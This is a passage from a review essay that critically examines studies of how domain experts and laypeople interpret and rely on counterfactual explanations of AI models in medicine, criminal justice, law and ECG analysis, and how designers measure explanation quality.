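Another assumption, which the paper's totals also seem to rest on, is that anyone who rejects a wrong output makes a right decision. But with three possible scores, a therapist can reject a wrong 2 and replace it with a wrong 1. This may have happened often. When the AI was wrong, seeing its output lowered laypeople's F1 score by 18 points out of 100 with the chart alone and by 14 points with counterfactuals. That 4-point difference is small for people who supposedly avoided 28 mistakes in 50 cases. Unless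 their unaided scores also differed between the two conditions, many of the rejections must have led to another wrong score.

The numbers are also very small. If the therapists had rejected four more right outputs instead of six, the break-even point would be 38%, and with eight it would be 55%. Each therapist saw only three right outputs per condition, so two unusually suspicious therapists could account for all six. An output counted as "right" if it matched the score of the one therapist who had labeled the videos, so some of the rejected outputs may have been cases where experienced therapists reasonably disagree.

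The calculation shows that a result from an experiment in which 62.5% of the AI's outputs were wrong can reverse when the AI is usually right, but 48% is not a reliable estimate of the threshold.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the counterfactuals themselves. Participants in that condition had more information, because they saw the chart as well. They also spent longer on each decision (70 seconds instead of 49 for therapists, and 80 instead of 63 for laypeople). Lee and Chew think counterfactuals work by prompting this extra thought, and compare them to "cognitive forcing functions", design features that slow people down or make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. But an equally long text about the patient's movements, without counterfactuals, might have kept therapists looking at the video just as long. To find out, researchers would need a third condition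 with such a text.

### Two radiologists and a shrinking heart

A counterfactual can also be a picture. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) uses short animations to explain a model that predicts six conditions from chest X-rays. If the model predicts an enlarged heart, for instance, the animation shows the same X-ray with the heart gradually shrinking.

The method uses an autoencoder, a program that compresses an image into a list of numbers, z, and then rebuilds the image from it. Write D for the part that rebuilds the image and f for the model's prediction. The method shifts the list to

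z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z

and rebuilds the image. The derivative gives the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, so a negative λ lowers the prediction, and a series of values for λ gives the frames of the animation. Changing the pixels directly would also lower the prediction, but often through tiny changes that no radiologist could see. Cohen and colleagues generally let the prediction fall by 30%, which may not always be enough to change a positive result to a negative one.

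Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years' experience, each looked at 240 positive predictions, half of them false. They saw every prediction twice, once with three older kinds of heat map, which highlight the pixels that affected the prediction most, and once with the animation and a heat map made from it. Each time they rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the model's prediction and whether the model had used the correct feature. An ideal explanation would raise their confidence in the true positives and lower it in the false ones.

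| Change in confidence with the animation | True positives | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All six conditions | +0.15 (p = 0.01) | +0.04 (p = 0.57) |
| Masses | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

The figures for masses and atelectasis come from *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023). According to its text, that paper highlights the earlier experiment, and its overall figures are identical to those from 2021, so the two reports cover a single study.

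The animations made the radiologists slightly more confident when the model was right, but did not make them less confident when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower confidence ratings for the false positives. They write that the result raises concerns about overconfidence, but add that some of the labels may have been wrong.

The paper doesn't test the difference between 0.15 and 0.04, so the two p-values don't show that the animations helped radiologists tell true positives from false ones. With 240 ratings of each kind, and treating the ratings as independent, the difference of 0.11 has a standard error of about 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance.

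The results for masses are more encouraging, plausibly because the animation could show radiologists what the model had reacted to. The model sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and the animation then showed the port shrinking. One of the radiologists similarly suspected that the model was predicting collapsed lungs from the chest tubes that doctors use to treat them. The radiologists used the counterfactual to learn about the model and noticed when it was relying on the wrong thing, which is very close to what the designers intended.

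But the figures for masses rest on about 40 ratings of each kind, and masses were one of six conditions that the researchers could have singled out. Counterfactuals used this way also can't reveal every error. If the model responds to the size of the heart but wrongly classifies it as enlarged, the animation will show the heart shrinking, just as it does when the model is right. A radiologist who reads the animation correctly learns that the model responded to the heart's size, but she still has to judge for herself whether the heart is too big.

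The radiologists rated the model's predictions but did not make diagnoses both with and without the explanation, so the study measures something closer to trust than to reliance.

### Larger experiments with laypeople

Seven therapists and two radiologists are too few to support firm conclusions. The larger experiments give more precise estimates, but they used online participants, so their results are less relevant to experts.

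In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) gave 559 US participants a task similar to the judges'. Each participant read the profiles of 30 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another crime before trial. A control group saw only the profiles, another group also saw a model's risk score, and four more saw the score with an explanation. Two of these four groups got feature attributions, and the other two got three counterfactuals for each defendant. The "diverse" counterfactuals could change any of the model's six features, while the "selective" ones could change only age, previous convictions and whether the charge was a felony.

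The researchers scored each estimate as 1 − (f − o)², where f is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the defendant committed another crime and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.75.

| What participants saw | Average score | Share of the model's advantage gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and all feature attributions | 0.76 | 54% |
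| Score and the top feature attributions | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% |

The last column shows how far each group closed the gap between people without the model and the model alone, which scored 0.80. All five groups did better than people who saw no risk score, but none of the explanations improved on showing the risk score without an explanation.

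People who saw diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than people who saw only the score on cases where the model had produced a false positive or a false negative (p < 0.05). No other explanation had this effect. They were also the only group whose opinion of the model's accuracy tracked how accurate it had been on their 30 cases. However, they did no better overall, so they probably did slightly worse on the cases the model got right. The averages are too close to be sure, but this is the same trade-off as with the therapists. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran many comparisons, so one or two results at p < 0.05 could be chance.

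Their participants' comments show that people used the same kind of explanation in different ways. One usually lowered the estimate if the defendant was near the age at which the model would have given a lower score, which is a sensible use of information about sensitivity. Another thought the model was "off base" because it would have given a lower score to a defendant with more juvenile charges. A third ignored the counterfactuals because they did not explain "why it decided the way it did". All three may have relied less on the model, but for different reasons.

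Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) counted greater reliance on the model as success in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. In early 2025, they asked 236 online participants to estimate Dutch house prices with a model's help. Some saw point counterfactuals, which give exact values that would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000. Others saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature. The rest saw feature importance scores or no explanation.

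Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses while seeing the model's prediction and the explanation. For the next 20 houses, they guessed both the price and the model's prediction. For the last 30, they chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a gift card.

| Compared with no explanation | Point counterfactuals | Interval counterfactuals |
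| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating prices with the model's help | No significant difference (p = 0.08) | More accurate (p < 0.05) |
| Guessing the model's prediction | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Choosing the model over oneself | No significant difference | More often (p < 0.01) |

Interval counterfactuals made people more willing to use the model but no better at predicting what it would do. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features of a house, because everyone then tended to choose the model. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, so the study doesn't show that interval counterfactuals work better than point counterfactuals.

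Participants were probably right to use the model more, since they tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, which they acknowledge would be necessary to find out whether the extra trust was warranted. The interval group might have put just as much trust in a model that was usually wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) shows why an experiment needs both right and wrong advice. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, not a significant difference. According to the paper, these results are not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between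 right and wrong advice (p = 0.39). The explanations may just have made people slightly more willing to follow all advice, the reverse of what seems to have happened to the therapists.

Language models can present counterfactuals in conversation. In Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert's *Show Me How* (2025), 34 people without technical knowledge of AI played patients and talked to a chatbot about their predicted risk of heart disease. A program generated counterfactuals that changed only things a patient can alter, and the chatbot turned them into advice. Of the 20 participants who had used such chatbots before, 65% looked at the accompanying charts to check the advice, compared with 29% of the 14 novices, who also rarely asked follow-up questions.

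Bhattacharya and colleagues take this as a sign that novices may over-rely on the chatbot, but say they did not measure this directly. They also found no false or harmful answers in the conversations. Accepting advice without checking it may be careless, but it is over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong.

The chatbot also changes how a reader can go wrong, because Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend prompting the language model to give causal reasons for its recommendations. A reader who then concludes that exercise would lower her risk got that claim from the chatbot rather than inferring it from the counterfactual alone. Whether the claim is right depends on the accuracy of the language model's information about heart disease, which the counterfactual can't confirm.

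### Studies with experts since 2025

Newer research with experts has done little to fill the gap. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched for studies up to November 2025 and found 51 in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. Five used counterfactuals. The largest of these had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts.

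Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations affect how readily clinicians accept wrong outputs. Two found that explanations made decisions safer, two found the opposite, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the unfavorable studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Both favorable studies used designs meant to prevent over-reliance, either by adding friction or by presenting contrasting explanations. According to the review's tables, one of these two also used counterfactuals. That is a reason for some optimism, but it doesn't separate the effect of the counterfactuals from that of the rest of the design.

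By contrast, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust found that explanations increased it. The trust results alone would have made explanations look much more beneficial.

Other recent studies either leave out counterfactuals or don't measure reliance. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation and found that half of them trusted false AI diagnoses. The abstract mentions text, images and combinations of the two, but not counterfactuals. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) reported a test in which five ophthalmologists sorted images into healthy and diseased. They got 81% right with real images and 78% with counterfactual ones. So the generated images contained realistic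 signs of disease, but the study didn't test whether seeing them would help an ophthalmologist catch the model's mistakes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents a newer method but leaves testing whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

Evidence about other kinds of explanation suggests that experts would resist wrong AI outputs better than laypeople do. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports experiments in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. Explanations written by a language model made laypeople more likely to follow the AI, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. The paper also notes that almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from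 bad. The therapists' results fit both observations. Wrong AI outputs harmed the therapists' scores less than the laypeople's, but the counterfactuals seem to have changed the therapists' willingness to accept the AI's scores more than their ability to judge them.

### Why reliance doesn't reveal how someone read an explanation

None of these experiments asked participants what the counterfactuals meant. Participants who accepted fewer wrong outputs may not have understood the explanation, because a misreading can lead to the same decision as a correct reading. For example, a therapist might see a score of 2 and read that it would have been 0 if the patient's elbow had moved less. The therapist could misinterpret this and still make the same decision as someone who understood it.

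| How she takes the sentence | Why she might reject the 2 |
| --- | --- |
| The score depends on the elbow measurement (intended) | She checks the elbow in the video, and the measurement looks wrong |
| The patient's elbow really did move less | She thinks that the patient has done worse than the score suggests |
| This is an argument for a 0 | She settles on a 1 as a compromise |
| The AI is unsure of its answer | She goes back to her own score |
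| The sentence is too confusing to use | She stops paying attention to the AI |

Lee and Chew's method would count all five cases as successes if the 2 is wrong and as failures if it is right, including the case in which she fully understood the sentence but misjudged the video.

One particularly likely mistake is to read the counterfactual as an argument for the other score. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) discusses "counter-explanations", which give evidence for an alternative to the AI's answer, and cites studies in which they reduced over-reliance. A counterfactual resembles a counter-explanation because it mentions another answer and the measurements that would go with it, but it contains no evidence that the other answer is correct. A therapist who confused the two would become more likely to reject both right and wrong outputs, much as the therapists in the experiment did. Their results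 would look the same if they had understood the counterfactuals and simply become more cautious, so we can't tell from the counts which happened.

Experts may also understand an explanation without changing how much they rely on the model. After the researchers explained the counterfactuals to the judges, most judges ignored the counterfactuals and kept their original decisions. An experiment that recorded only those decisions could not have distinguished these judges from ones who had never read the explanation.

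## What experts say in surveys and interviews

Researchers who show counterfactuals to domain experts usually ask them how good the explanations are, and less often what the explanations mean. The answers can't establish whether the experts read them correctly, but they show what experts expect from an explanation, and those expectations can lead to misreadings.

The most detailed survey is *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (July 2026), in which Bowman Brown and colleagues questioned 39 nurses and physicians at two US university health systems. The clinicians assessed a neural network, trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, that estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers took five records from the 5% of patients at highest risk and altered some of the values to raise the risk further. An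 experienced clinician confirmed that the altered records looked realistic and described patients in danger.

Each participant saw three explanations per patient, in random order: a feature attribution, a rule and a counterfactual. The rule listed conditions that together were enough to keep the patient in the riskiest 5%. To build the counterfactual, the program replaced as few of the patient's features as possible with measurements from other patients until the predicted risk fell out of the top 5%. In one example, it replaced the patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen supply. The screen showed the real measurements as blue lines and the borrowed ones as red dotted lines.

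Participants then rated their agreement with several statements from −2 ("I disagree strongly") to +2 ("I agree strongly").

| Average agreement | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| It helped me understand how the model makes predictions | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

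All of these averages fall between "neutral" (0) and "I agree somewhat" (+1). Attributions did significantly better than counterfactuals on each statement, but the differences were no longer significant when participants rated each type of explanation again at the end.

Participants were harsher about counterfactuals in their written comments. Of the 23 comments about counterfactuals, 15 were purely negative and 4 purely positive, while 15 of the 24 comments about attributions were positive. Even so, of the 18 participants who wanted to see several types of explanation together, 15 included counterfactuals and 15 included attributions.

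### What it means to report understanding

The survey did not check whether clinicians who said they understood an explanation really did. Suppose a nurse takes the red dotted lines for treatment targets. She would find the chart clear and agree that she understood it. In the example above, she would also conclude that the patient needs less oxygen. But the model has probably learned that patients on more oxygen tend to be sicker, and turning the oxygen down could do serious harm. There is no sign that any participant made this mistake, but the survey would have recorded it as understanding.

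A patient with the borrowed measurements could still be at higher risk than nine out of ten others, because the program stops as soon as the predicted risk leaves the top 5%. It would therefore be a mistake, though a less dramatic one, to think that such a patient would be safe.

The survey's ratings may measure more than comprehension. Participants who began with more trust in machine learning reported understanding the explanations better, by 0.34 for each extra point of trust (p = .047), which is more than the gap between attributions and counterfactuals. Perhaps people who trust these models have used them more and do understand them better, but they may also rate an explanation as understandable to express goodwill towards the technology.

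The trust ratings have a similar weakness. A clinician had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants never saw the model raise a false alarm. Greater trust was harmless here, but the reliance experiments showed that trust can rise without people getting better at noticing errors.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a 2024 review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, describes a 2023 study of 41 medical practitioners by Mohammad Naiseh and colleagues. According to the review, participants found counterfactuals and examples of similar patients easier to understand than the other explanations. They were also more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

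Counterfactuals ranked above feature attributions for ease of understanding in that study but below them in the 2026 survey. The format may account for some of the difference, because a sentence about one or two features is easier to take in than a chart of three to five features over time. Neither ranking necessarily holds for counterfactuals in general.

### Changing one's mind about the patient

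The 2026 survey also measured the explanations' effect without relying on participants' opinions of them. Before seeing any explanation, each clinician looked at a table of the patient's measurements and ranked the five features that most strongly indicated a high risk of deterioration. Clinicians could revise their ranking after each explanation. On average, they changed the rank of 0.81 features after an attribution, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. Since any revision changes the rank of at least one feature, they must have left the ranking unchanged after at least 46% of the counterfactuals.

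Brown and colleagues count these revisions as useful influence and compare the explanation to a second opinion. Their case is reasonable, because finding out what the model responds to can teach a clinician something about the patient. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of admissions may respond to a sign that a busy clinician has overlooked. If the counterfactual includes the breathing rate, for example, she might look at the table again, notice that the rate has been climbing for hours, and move it up her list.

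But the same revision could also come from a misreading. The clinicians were ranking signs that the patient was in danger, whereas the counterfactual described what would have changed the model's output. The program included breathing rate because it belonged to the smallest set of borrowed features that lowered the prediction far enough. It chose from a random sample of 100 patients, and a different sample might have produced a different set. A clinician who ranks breathing rate higher just because it appears on the chart is treating a result of this search as a fact about her patient. Many lay readers in the comprehension tests took the named features to be the most important ones for the model. She would be going further by taking them to be the most important ones for the patient.

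The number of revisions is the same in both cases. The larger effect of attributions doesn't settle the question either. Attributions rank features outright, and these showed more features than the counterfactuals did (an average of 5.6, compared with 3.8), which gave clinicians more to react to. It would help to know whether the clinicians who changed their ranking had gone back to the patient's data or relied on the explanation alone. Researchers could check this, because clinicians had the option of reopening the table of measurements before revising.

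### "We all know that"

Interviews give a better idea of what experts look for. *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust* (Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues, 2020) and *Explainable recommendation* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2021) describe a think-aloud study of 16 doctors and pharmacists who screen chemotherapy prescriptions in the UK. Each participant worked through ten invented cases in which a mock-up of an AI tool recommended confirming or rejecting a prescription. The tool used five types of explanation, including counterfactuals, and each type appeared once with a correct recommendation and once with an incorrect one.

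One participant, P8, read that the tool would have approved a prescription if the patient had been 50, and called this "irrational" because "patient age is not something we can change". P8 had expected something a clinician could act on, such as a blood test. P8 was reading the counterfactual as recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different result. The counterfactual was still useful as information about the tool, because it showed that the recommendation depended on the patient's age. A pharmacist could then ask whether age ought to matter for this drug.

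P6 objected to another counterfactual about age for nearly the opposite reason, saying "we all know that". P6 presumably meant that everyone knew the medical fact, but the counterfactual was evidence that the tool had learned it too. P6 seems to have expected to learn something about patients from the explanation, and skipped it when it offered nothing new.

Not all reactions were negative. P11 ignored a long explanation of the tool's general logic but read the counterfactual, which was shorter. Across all five types of explanation, participants properly applied the explanation in 46% of the 160 decisions and skipped or misapplied it in the rest.

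One kind of misapplication was misinterpretation, where someone misunderstood an explanation and drew a wrong conclusion from it. The researchers listed only errors that occurred with all five types of explanation, so some participants must have misinterpreted counterfactuals. But this rule would also have excluded misreadings that only counterfactuals cause. For example, if several pharmacists had believed that a patient's age had really changed, as the judges believed criminal records had, the researchers would not have listed this error.

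The wording of a counterfactual can also make it easy to misread. The research protocol for *Explainable recommendation* includes one that the researchers showed to eight other doctors who were helping to redesign the tool. It begins "The patient would have a cancer with 67% confidence" and then gives two conditions, a first sexual intercourse at 29 and 13 years of hormonal contraceptives. The sentence doesn't mention the model, so a doctor who read it literally would take it as a claim about what causes cancer. The first condition was also impossible, because the patient in the example was only 27.

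### Legal experts

Lawyers judge explanations by a different standard. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports nine questionnaires from academics and practitioners who work on AI and law, and interviews with six legal professionals. The case was a bank's automated decision on a credit application. The explanations included feature attributions and contrastive explanations. Contrastive explanations are closely related to counterfactuals and describe a similar applicant who got a different result.

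The researchers asked whether such explanations make a decision understandable and let someone check that it was lawful and fair, as the GDPR requires. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed and depended largely on how well an explanation would help the applicant exercise her rights. These findings cover both the attributions and the contrastive explanations, so they don't show that one type was worse.

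A lawyer might want more than a counterfactual. An applicant who is told "With an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan" learns what the income threshold was, but not why the bank set it there or whether it was allowed to. State and colleagues argue that the applicant must receive enough information to understand the reasons and the normative basis for the decision. In its 2025 ruling on credit checks, the EU Court of Justice was more open to counterfactuals like this one about income.

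A lawyer who calls a counterfactual inadequate for these reasons may have fully understood it, since her complaint is that it addresses a different question from the legal one.

### Cardiologists and altered heartbeats

Two studies from late 2025 asked heart specialists about counterfactuals for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) explains a neural network that checks ECGs for six abnormalities. The program copies pieces of a healthy person's ECG, usually only two or three, into the patient's until the network classifies the result as normal.

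Seven clinicians specializing in cardiology rated the altered traces from 1 ("misleading") to 5 ("very helpful"). The average was 3.69, a little below "helpful". (The paper is inconsistent about the details. It gives the number of ECGs as both 47 and 60, and thanks nine clinicians for taking part, one of whom is a co-author.)

The clinicians rated how far the explanation made "the diagnostic criteria for the abnormal ECG more apparent", which is a question about cardiology. An altered trace could make the criteria clear by showing a healthy heartbeat next to a diseased one, as a textbook does, even if the clinicians learned nothing about the model. The ratings therefore can't show whether they understood the trace as information about the model.

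For four ECGs, more than half of the ratings were "slightly misleading" or "misleading". Yet if the altered traces changed the network's output to "normal", as the method intends, they accurately showed what the network does and may even have exposed faults in it.

| Altered trace | The experts' objection | What it could reveal about the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate still about 50 beats a minute (two ECGs) | The heart is still too slow | It uses a lower cut-off than the experts do, or relies on something other than heart rate |
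| One conduction fault gone, but another introduced (one ECG) | The trace now shows an atrioventricular block | It overlooks some of these blocks |
| Parts of the signal flat or distorted (one ECG) | Those parts contain no meaningful data, perhaps because a lead came off | It can classify a defective recording as normal |

A missed atrioventricular block is an especially plausible error, because on test data the network missed 36% of first-degree blocks, the only kind it was trained to detect. A cardiologist who noticed the block in the altered trace and asked why the network had called the trace normal would have found a real weakness.

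Li and colleagues attribute the poor explanations to bad recordings, inconsistent labels and differences between the patient and the person whose ECG the program drew on. They also point out that such explanations, even when cardiologists rate them as misleading, can help developers find corrupted data and labeling errors.

Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, interviewed three practitioners whose experience reading ECGs ranged from 3 to more than 40 years. The paper calls a counterfactual valid if it changes the model's output as intended, and clinically plausible if a clinician would recognize the change as physiologically meaningful.

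The practitioners cared a great deal about plausibility. When a counterfactual turned a normal ECG into one that the model classified as a heart attack, they expected the changes to appear in the leads that correspond to the damaged part of the heart, and changes in other leads worried them. But they did not dismiss every unexpected change, and acknowledged that the model sometimes drew attention to subtle features they might have missed.

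A more natural-looking counterfactual can be less accurate. The researchers' program starts from another person's ECG, and one version lines up that person's heartbeats with the patient's. Every counterfactual changed the model's output as intended without this alignment, but only 81% did with it. Among aligned counterfactuals meant to produce a diagnosis of hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, only 13% did. In the other 87%, a cardiologist who was told that the model would have diagnosed hypertrophy from the altered trace would be misinformed, and she couldn't discover the error by looking at the trace.

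### Plausible to the expert or true of the model

The clinicians tended to judge counterfactuals against what they knew about their field. P6 rejected one for being medically obvious, and the cardiologists rejected others for being medically wrong. Designers intend a counterfactual to describe the model, which may be wrong, so an accurate description of a faulty model can look like a bad explanation.

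Interviews about AI-generated hospital alerts suggest the same tendency. Seven of the clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations that fit their own mental model, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Others were open to disagreement, and one senior doctor described having to "rethink" if an explanation was plausible. Judging explanations by their plausibility is sensible when diagnosing a patient, but it works less well for checking the model. A faulty model will often produce implausible explanations, and a doctor who dismisses them may miss the fault.

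Experts can have good reasons to care about plausibility. A counterfactual about a 27-year-old who first had intercourse at 29 shows how a model treats a patient who can't exist, which is of little use in a clinic. A clinician who sees a nonsensical explanation may also conclude that the model is unreliable and stop using it. She could be right, even if she rates the explanation as misleading. A single scale from "misleading" to "very helpful" doesn't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a bad model.

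Some experts can tell the two apart, as the radiologists did when an animated X-ray showed an implanted port shrinking. The animation may have made the model's mistake easier to recognize than a list of altered measurements would have.

None of these studies was designed to test how much plausibility matters to experts compared with accuracy, and several had only a handful of participants. Researchers could test this by showing cardiologists altered ECGs, some medically plausible and some not, with only half of each kind changing the network's output. The cardiologists would see the output for each trace, then answer separately whether the trace makes medical sense and whether it is true that the alteration reverses the network's diagnosis. If they judge explanations mainly by their fit with cardiology, they will tend to answer yes to the second question for plausible traces, even when the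 output stayed the same. If they read explanations as descriptions of the network, their answers to that question will match the output, even for traces they consider medical nonsense.

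## Studies of designers and their measures of quality

A reader can also misunderstand an explanation because its designer misjudged what the reader knows or wants to know. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) studied how well developers judge this by having 194 graduate students explain a medical device to people outside computer science. The students were taking a course on software engineering and machine learning, and 63% had already done data science in an internship, a research project or a job.

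The invented device photographs a patient's eye and rates diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina that can cause blindness) from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics. The students received a trained neural network and had about eight hours to produce general documentation and an explanation of a single patient's result.

In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six versions of a policy. The short versions contained a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which asks for plain language and explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". The long versions added a list of requirements, such as describing the device's limitations and writing for untrained users at an eighth-grade reading level. Some versions also gave a purpose, either preserving people's dignity or helping people and AI work together. None of these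 differences had much effect.

In the second experiment, all 70 students received the long policy and lost marks if they didn't follow it. They also knew that the documentation was for nurses and the individual explanation for patients. They met more of the requirements, but most of their explanations still suited neither group.

| Failure | Example | How common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unintelligible even to experts, or technically wrong | A list of numerical scores for the top row of pixels in the photograph | 7% of individual explanations, 12% of general ones |
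| Required knowledge of machine learning | Terms such as "confusion matrix" | 88% of all solutions |
| Required medical knowledge | "Neovascularization", in a text for patients | 22% of individual explanations |
| Ignored how people would use the device | Accuracy figures for different groups of patients, with no advice on which groups need extra care | 66% |

Only four of the individual explanations passed an automated test of eighth-grade reading level. The test counts syllables and words per sentence, so it overstates the difficulty of medical writing. One explanation that the researchers praised begins "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition", then describes the condition and urges the patient to see a specialist. Its three sentences score at about grade 11. Patients could probably have followed more than four of the explanations.

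The 88% figure is a better guide. It implies that at most one solution in eight was within the intended users' reach, and some of those had other faults. But the researchers made this judgement themselves, and no nurse or patient read the explanations.

Hardly any of the explanations were counterfactual. In the first experiment, 98% of the individual explanations highlighted part of the eye image, and almost half of all explanations showed highlighted areas without describing what they meant. A counterfactual is stated in words, but a developer who leaves a highlighted area unexplained could just as easily forget to mention that the counterfactual assumes all other features stay the same.

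In their written reflections, almost all the students complained that it was hard to write plainly, but they rarely mentioned the difficulty of knowing what a nurse or patient would want explained.

### How AI students and others read the same robots

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 crowd-workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically and used the same algorithm. One gave reasons for its moves in everyday language, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the algorithm's estimates of how good each available move is.

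The researchers meant only the first robot to justify its actions and included the other two as baselines, but participants found explanations in all three. The AI students ranked the numbers as less understandable than the announcements (p = .002), but ranked the robot that displayed them as more intelligent (p = .011). Many thought they could use the numbers to debug the robot, including some who admitted they didn't know what the numbers meant. The crowd-workers generally preferred the announcements, which some took as confirmation that the robot was working properly. A few also considered the robot with the numbers intelligent because they couldn't understand it.

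The rankings exaggerate these opinions somewhat, because participants couldn't rank the robots as equally intelligent. The students were partly right about debugging, since Q-values show which move has the highest estimated value, though not why. The groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge of AI. But the written comments show fairly clearly that both groups inferred things from the displays that the researchers hadn't meant to convey.

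Neither group was made up of domain experts, and the robots didn't give counterfactuals. The result is still relevant because AI students often become designers. A team that tested the robots on its own members might have kept the numbers, which the crowd-workers could make little use of.

Ehsan and colleagues state what they intended each robot's output to do, but they don't report recording specific intended interpretations in advance. Nahar and colleagues asked students to describe their solutions and, in the first experiment, to choose their readers, but not to write down what a reader should conclude. None of the studies discussed below asked designers to write this down either.

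### What the computed measures leave out

Designers more often judge counterfactuals with measures that a program can compute without human readers. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones. The table applies four of them to the explanation that the college applicant, who has a grade of 4 and one year's experience, would have passed with two years.

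| Measure | What it computes | Result for the applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | Whether the model's output changes as intended | Yes, since 10 points is a pass |
| Proximity | The distance between the real and altered inputs | One year of experience, on the designer's chosen scale |
| Sparsity | How many features differ | One |
| Plausibility | How realistic the altered input is, for instance its average distance from the five most similar past applicants | Good if similar people have applied before |

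All four results stay the same if the applicant thinks that the college has actually credited her with another year.

Validity is necessary for the explanation to be true. The other three measures rest on assumptions about people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) criticize these assumptions as mostly intuition in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*. An explanation that compares a house with 2 rooms to one with 2.312 rooms does well on proximity but makes no sense. On sparsity, they describe studies by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes well above those with one.

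Plausibility is the hardest quality to define because designers use the word for different things, including closeness to the original input, changes to suitable features, and resemblance to the training data. They then tend to test a method by measuring the same property it was designed to have. A method built to stay near the training data will naturally score well on that measure, but the score doesn't show that anyone finds its explanations plausible.

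The 7% figure mentioned earlier comes from Keane and colleagues, who found that only 7 of the 100 papers that introduced a counterfactual method compared it with another method in a user study. Researchers often cite the figure as the share of methods that anyone has tested on users, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) does in its abstract. But of the 117 papers Keane and colleagues surveyed, 36 included some kind of user study and 25 tested the specific method that the paper proposed. So about a quarter of the methods had been tested on users in some form by 2021, but there was evidence for very few of them that users did better with one method than another.

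Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) later found an even lower rate in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, with human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). Their count covers all of explainable AI and presumably includes many papers that don't propose a method. Their keyword search could also have missed studies that described their participants in unusual terms. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that testing has become rarer.

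### Checking the measures against people

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven computed measures of quality with the opinions of 167 people recruited online. The 85 counterfactuals explained predictions of whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese someone was, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of them on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

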